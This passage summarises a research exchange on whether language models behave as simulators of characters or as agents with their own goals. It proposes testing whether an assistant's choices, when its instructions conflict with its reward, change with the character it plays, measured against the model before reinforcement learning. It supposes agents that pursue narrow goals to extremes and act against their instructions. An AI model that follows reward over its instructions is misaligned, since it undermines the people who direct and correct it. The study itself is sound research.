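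One reader objected to treating simulators and agents as alternatives, arguing that a model trained on human writing already simulates people, who have goals. In the reader's view, training it to follow instructions mostly makes helpful and honest characters more likely, since users can still easily prompt it to play other kinds of people. The researchers replied that acting like an agent doesn't show that a system is simulating one, and cited AlphaZero as a counterexample. The reader later decided the disagreement was mostly about terminology.

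A model that is mainly a simulator should behave differently from one that is mainly an agent. The researchers expect the simulator to pick up broad goals that resemble human values, and the agent to have narrower goals that it pursues to extremes. If the simulated character makes the choices, changing the character should change what the assistant does when its instructions conflict with its reward. If the trained model makes them, some tendencies should persist whether it plays a cautious doctor or a reckless gambler. But a tendency that appears in every character could also come from the human writing that all the characters are based on, so an experimenter would need to run the same test on the model before its reinforcement learning.
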